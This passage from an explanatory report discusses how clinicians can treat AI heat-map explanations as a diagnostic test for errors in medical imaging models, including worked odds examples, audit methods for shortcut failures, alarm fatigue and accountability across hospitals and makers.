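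The amendment may also weaken the duties before they take effect. *AI Act Documents* reproduces a new paragraph that allows limits on the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 wherever device law already gives equal or better protection. Those articles cover transparency and human oversight, but not the hospitals' duties in Article 26. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to settle the details. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that the Commission had already proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for these products.

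Makers also lack agreed technical standards for meeting the requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers update, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. A European hospital that buys an X-ray model before August 2028 therefore can't count on the AI Act to get it subgroup results or a statement of the model's known weaknesses, and would do better to ask for them in the contract.

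## How should clinicians use an explanation to look for faults?

Some of a model's outputs will be wrong, however well the hospital has tested it. A doctor can treat the explanation shown with each output as a diagnostic test for errors. This test helps only if explanations look odd more often when the output is wrong than when it is right.

In a hypothetical example, a pneumonia model gives 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The doctor finds the explanation implausible for 60 per cent of the wrong outputs and 20 per cent of the right ones.

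| Explanation | Wrong outputs | Right outputs | Share of outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks implausible | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Looks plausible | 40 | 720 | 5% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Before she looks at the explanation, the chance of an error is 10 per cent. An implausible explanation raises it to 25 per cent (60 of 240), and a plausible one lowers it to about 5 per cent (40 of 760). The general rule uses odds:

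new odds of error = old odds of error × (share of wrong outputs with such an explanation / share of right outputs with one)

The odds before seeing the explanation are 100 / 900, or 0.11. An implausible explanation multiplies them by 60 / 20, or 3, which gives odds of 0.33, or a probability of 25 per cent. A plausible explanation multiplies the original odds by 40 / 80, which halves them.

If the explanation looks implausible equally often for right and wrong outputs, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and an implausible explanation doesn't help the doctor tell whether the output is wrong. The chest heat maps that Chapagai and colleagues tested at two American hospitals were about as uninformative as this.

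An odd explanation is therefore a reason to check the output, but a plausible one doesn't justify skipping a check the doctor would otherwise have made. In this example, 40 of the 100 wrong outputs have plausible explanations. A plausible explanation is even less reassuring where most positive results are false. In the clinic where 2 per cent of patients have pneumonia, 98 of 116 positive results were wrong. With the same rates of odd explanations, nearly three quarters of the positive results with plausible explanations would still be wrong.

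An odd explanation doesn't prove an error either, since 180 of the 240 odd explanations in the example accompany correct outputs. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of chest X-rays, three radiologists judged the explanations separately from the model's advice, because an explanation can contain a lot of false information even when the prediction is correct. An explanation can also look odd because it is unfaithful to the model, because the model reached the right answer through a shortcut, or because the doctor doesn't recognise a real sign of disease.

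She also has to avoid counting her own opinion twice. If she sees nothing wrong in the left lung, a heat map that highlights it will look implausible to her, but mostly because she already disagrees with the model.

### Measuring the test

The rates of 60 and 20 per cent are invented, so nobody should use them for a real product. In *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022) came fairly close to measuring what a hospital would need to know. They trained a network to sort gliomas, a type of brain tumour, into lower and higher grades using four kinds of MRI scan of each patient. It was right about 88 per cent of the time. They then made heat maps with 16 methods and scored each map by how much of its heat fell inside the tumour, giving more weight to the kinds of scan in which the tumour mattered more to the network's accuracy.

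For 12 of the 16 methods, the scores of right and wrong outputs differed by more than chance would explain. But the two sets of scores overlapped, so a score may be of little help with one patient, and the researchers doubted that doctors could use the maps as a warning. The review *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological Disorders* also reports that 16 methods tested on gliomas and knee lesions were all inadequate for clinical use.

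The score is a stand-in for a doctor's judgement, and doctors' judgements of heat maps may vary a great deal. When six neurosurgeons rated the maps, their agreement was 0.16, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An explanation could therefore be a useful test for one doctor but not for another. Jin and colleagues also noticed that doctors tended to assume the maps were completely faithful. They tended to accept or reject the network's suggestion according to whether the map looked right, without knowing how often that test was wrong.

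A hospital could use past cases with confirmed diagnoses to measure how often explanations seem implausible when the output is wrong and when it is right. Doctors would judge each explanation without knowing whether the output was right. The hospital would need many wrong outputs, because with only 100, a true rate of 60 per cent could easily be measured as anything from 50 to 70 per cent.

Under the framework in *Evaluating Explainability*, the hospital or maker would run cheaper checks before any study with doctors. It would use existing images to check whether the explanations are consistent, plausible and faithful, in that order, and drop any method that fails. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review of explanations in medical imaging, found that only 10 studies (8 per cent) had validated the explanations with human experts. It recommends that at least two radiologists independently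 judge plausibility before a hospital uses explanations for high-stakes diagnoses. Two may not be enough, given how little the neurosurgeons agreed.

### A procedure for one case

Even a weak test can be worth using if the doctor knows what to do with the result. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a guide for radiologists by Aktas, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and Durak, appeared in the journal *Diagnostic and Interventional Radiology* in August. Its advice, together with the experiments on clinicians, suggests a procedure with six steps:

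1. Read the image and write down a diagnosis before looking at the model's output.
2. Check that the patient and the scan resemble those in the model's tests.
3. Look at the explanation, and look for artefacts that are known to mislead this model.
4. Get evidence that doesn't come from the model.
5. Decide what to do for the patient.
6. Report any discrepancy.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure, and most of it is expert advice.

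The first step has the most direct evidence. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw the model's results with the X-ray. The other eight had to record their own findings before seeing the model's results, and could then revise them. When the model flagged a finding, the first group agreed 71 per cent of the time and the second group 65 per cent.

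This resistance made radiologists more accurate when the model was wrong but less accurate when it was right. For the findings on which radiologists disagree least, those who recorded their own reading first were right 66 per cent of the time when the model was wrong, compared with 62 per cent for the others. When the model was right, they were right 94 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for the others. These differences are small, and the study had only 19 participants. The model was more accurate overall than either group, so greater independence from it did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average.

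They also rarely changed their minds, revising only about 5 per cent of the findings on which they had disagreed with the model. When they disagreed, they were less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion. A doctor who records her own reading and then refuses to reconsider it gets no benefit from the remaining steps. The radiologists saw the model's confidence but no heat maps, so we don't know from this study whether an explanation would have persuaded more of them.

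The second step is based on expert advice, though there is strong evidence that a model's accuracy can fall on unfamiliar patients and scanners. The radiologists' guide adds that the quality of explanations may fall too. An odd heat map might therefore mean that the scan is unlike those the model learned from. If the patient or scan falls outside the range the model was tested on, the doctor can disregard the output and rely on her own reading.

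For the third step, the guide suggests asking whether the model is responding to labels, artefacts or patient identifiers. A clinician can answer this more easily if she knows which artefacts to look for. In the dog-breed experiment, users who had been warned and shown concept scores rejected the faulty network, which is weak evidence for giving doctors a list of artefacts.

One artefact on such a list might be a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to remove the trapped air in a pneumothorax. Some networks that detect pneumothorax have relied on the drain. If the model reports a pneumothorax and the heat map highlights a drain, the doctor should look for the air herself. The more dangerous case is a patient with a pneumothorax who has no drain yet, because the model may miss the disease and the heat map will have no drain to highlight. She should therefore check whether a drain is present,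 whatever the map shows.

The fourth step is also expert advice. The guide recommends that a radiologist confirm a finding independently even when the heat map is in the right place. She could compare the X-ray with an earlier one, order a laboratory test, or ask a colleague who hasn't seen the output. A second heat map of the same network wouldn't be independent confirmation. If two explanation methods disagree, the guide warns her against choosing the one that fits her own opinion. It recommends that she consult the validation data, report the disagreement to the maker or the hospital's informatics team, and judge the image for herself.

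Independent evidence can change the odds much more than an explanation does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a colleague disagrees with 80 per cent of the model's wrong outputs and 10 per cent of its right ones. After an odd explanation, the chance of an error was 25 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if the colleague disagrees with the output and falls to 7 per cent if she agrees. This assumes that her mistakes are unrelated to whatever made the explanation look odd.

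For the fifth step, a 7 per cent chance of error may be low enough to prescribe antibiotics but too high to operate.

The last step is worth taking even if the patient is unharmed. A useful report includes the image, the software version, the output, the explanation, the doctor's first reading and the eventual diagnosis. She should also report a correct output if its explanation suggests a shortcut. In *The medical algorithmic audit*, Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022) count a correct output as an error if the model reached it by a clearly flawed process, because the same process is likely to cause mistakes later.

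### Finding patterns across a department

One doctor may never notice a fault that is obvious across many patients. Suppose a fault affects one X-ray in 200. A doctor who reads 20 X-rays a day will see it about once every ten working days, and may dismiss it. Ten such doctors will see it about once a day between them. If they all report these cases to the same person, that person has a good chance of noticing what the X-rays have in common.

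Liu and colleagues call a repeated pattern of this kind a failure mode, meaning a tendency to go wrong under certain conditions. Their audit is a way to find failure modes before they hurt anyone. It begins with a list of what might go wrong, which could draw on doctors' reports, faults researchers have found in similar models, and which groups of patients were scarce in the training data.

The department can't test everything at once, so it has to rank the risks. In an audit of a model that detects hip fractures, the auditors scored each risk from 1 to 4 for severity and again for frequency. A severity of 4 meant the failure could injure or kill a patient, and a frequency of 4 meant it could happen several times a day. Liu and colleagues stress that the combined score is only for deciding which risks to examine first, so a low score doesn't mean the model is safe.

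The department then tests each suspected shortcut on images with and without it. For the chest drain, it might collect 200 X-rays of patients with a pneumothorax, 100 with a drain and 100 without. Suppose the model detects the pneumothorax in 95 of the X-rays with a drain and 60 of those without. If four in five of the hospital's pneumothorax patients have drains, the model's overall sensitivity is 88 per cent, which hides how often it misses a pneumothorax in patients without drains.

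The gap doesn't prove that the model relies on drains, because patients with drains may have had more air around the lung, which is easier to see. To find out, the department could erase the drains from copies of the X-rays and run the model again. If it still finds about 95, the drains probably didn't cause the gap. If it finds many fewer, they probably did, although clumsy editing could also lower the figure. The department should run the same comparison on patients without a pneumothorax to see whether drains cause false alarms.

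Other artefacts are easier to add than to remove. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes earlier research in which a network rated harmless moles as more suspicious when the skin beside them had surgical markings. A clinic could test its own product by photographing harmless moles before and after drawing the marks. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers’ Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, a review of how hospitals check imaging models, also suggests testing them on especially difficult cases and on some deliberately corrupted images.

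The department can run all of these tests by submitting images and receiving outputs, without access to the model's weights. Liu and colleagues argue that makers should provide a way to do this.

*Toward universal representations of the living* proposes an audit that looks inside the model. The auditor freezes the network and trains a classifier to predict the hospital, department or scanner from the network's internal numbers. This classifier is a probe, so if it can identify the scanner, that would be a reason to suspect that the scanner affects the output and to test whether it does.

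To find faults that nobody anticipated, auditors look through the model's false positives and missed cases for shared features and for surprising mistakes, such as an obvious fracture that the model missed. They compare these errors with cases the model got right. Heat maps can help because an auditor can view hundreds of them together, though Liu and colleagues consider such tools too weak to assess risk on their own.

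Auditors who search for patterns will also find some that aren't real. Suppose they compare 20 independent groups of patients, using a statistical test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. Even if the model works equally well for all of them, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one group will seem to have a problem. The department should confirm any pattern on a large enough set of new patients.

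A hospital that finds a fault can send the maker the images that show it, with similar images that don't, so the maker can reproduce it. The maker can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its intended use. In the meantime, the hospital can add human checks, stop using the model for some patients or withdraw it. If the model misses pneumothorax in patients without drains, for example, the hospital shouldn't use it to decide which X-rays can wait.

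*From explanation to intervention* (Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2024) describes another possible repair. The researchers' software translates part of a network into rules that clinicians can review. The clinicians then remove the filters that have no clinical meaning, and the researchers say this need not make the model less accurate. This might remove a shortcut, but the shortcut could remain if the filter responsible looks medically sensible. After any repair, the hospital has to repeat the tests.

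### Time and false alarms

Checking only the outputs with odd explanations can save time, but it lets some errors through. Suppose a doctor needs ten seconds to look at an explanation and two minutes to check an output properly. For the 1,000 outputs in the first example, she would spend nearly three hours looking at explanations and eight hours checking the 240 outputs with odd explanations, or nearly 11 hours in total. If her checks were perfect, she would find 60 errors, at about 11 minutes each, and miss 40. Checking all 1,000 outputs without looking at explanations would take 33 hours and find all 100 errors, at 20 minutes each.

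Some explanations also take too long to produce. In Jin and colleagues' tests, Grad-CAM took 0.6 seconds per patient, while a method that repeatedly removes different combinations of image regions took 34 minutes on average. Recording a reading before seeing the AI's may take less extra time than doctors fear. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, radiologists who did so spent an average of 191 seconds on each X-ray, against 189 for the others, though individuals varied too much for the study to rule out a difference. Still, in a survey cited by Ngan and colleagues, only 25 per cent of radiologists who used AI to help with diagnosis reported a lighter workload.

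Doctors may also stop responding to warnings if most of them are false, a problem called alarm fatigue. This gets worse as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose only 20 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, and explanations look odd at the same rates as before. Then 12 wrong outputs and 196 right ones will have odd explanations, so 94 per cent of the odd explanations will be false alarms. A doctor who repeatedly finds nothing wrong may reasonably stop checking. A model can also produce many alerts and still miss many cases, as a widely used sepsis model did in an evaluation cited in *Toward universal representations of the living*.

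The software can give fewer warnings if the doctor decides first and is warned only when its answer differs from hers. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a version in which the software lists plausible diagnoses and warns the doctor only if hers isn't among them. This fits well with recording her own reading first, but she will get no warning when she and the model make the same mistake.

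The wording of a warning may also matter. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians to read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline and choose between sending medical help and calling the police. Some got advice from a model that the researchers had biased to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Clinicians' odds of calling the police were 2.8 times as high when this model recommended it as when it didn't, but the model had no clear effect when it only flagged a risk of violence.

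Milder wording also reduced the effect of good advice. With an unbiased model, a recommendation multiplied the odds by 2.7 and a flag by only 1.6. Choosing between police and medical help is also very different from reading an X-ray. But a hospital could reasonably prefer "possible opacity, left base" to "treat for pneumonia", particularly while it is still investigating the model's faults.

### Who is answerable

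According to the radiologists' guide, radiologists remain professionally accountable for their clinical judgements, but legal liability for harm may be shared with hospitals, makers and others, depending on the country and the circumstances. Liu and colleagues hold institutions accountable for choosing to use a model, and point out that institutions can use an audit to show they took that responsibility seriously. The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) describes monitoring as a joint duty of users and developers. In the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, Liu says audits probably work best when clinicians and makers collaborate.

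When people share responsibility, they can easily wait for each other to act, so a hospital should name the person who receives doctors' reports and has the authority to restrict the model. It should also be realistic about what one doctor can know. Suppose a doctor accepts the model's negative result for a patient without a chest drain and misses a pneumothorax. She is responsible for how carefully she read the X-ray. If the department had warned her that the model misses such cases, she is also responsible for relying on it too much. But if the department had received ten reports of the same mistake and told nobody, she had no way to know about the pattern, and the department should answer for that.
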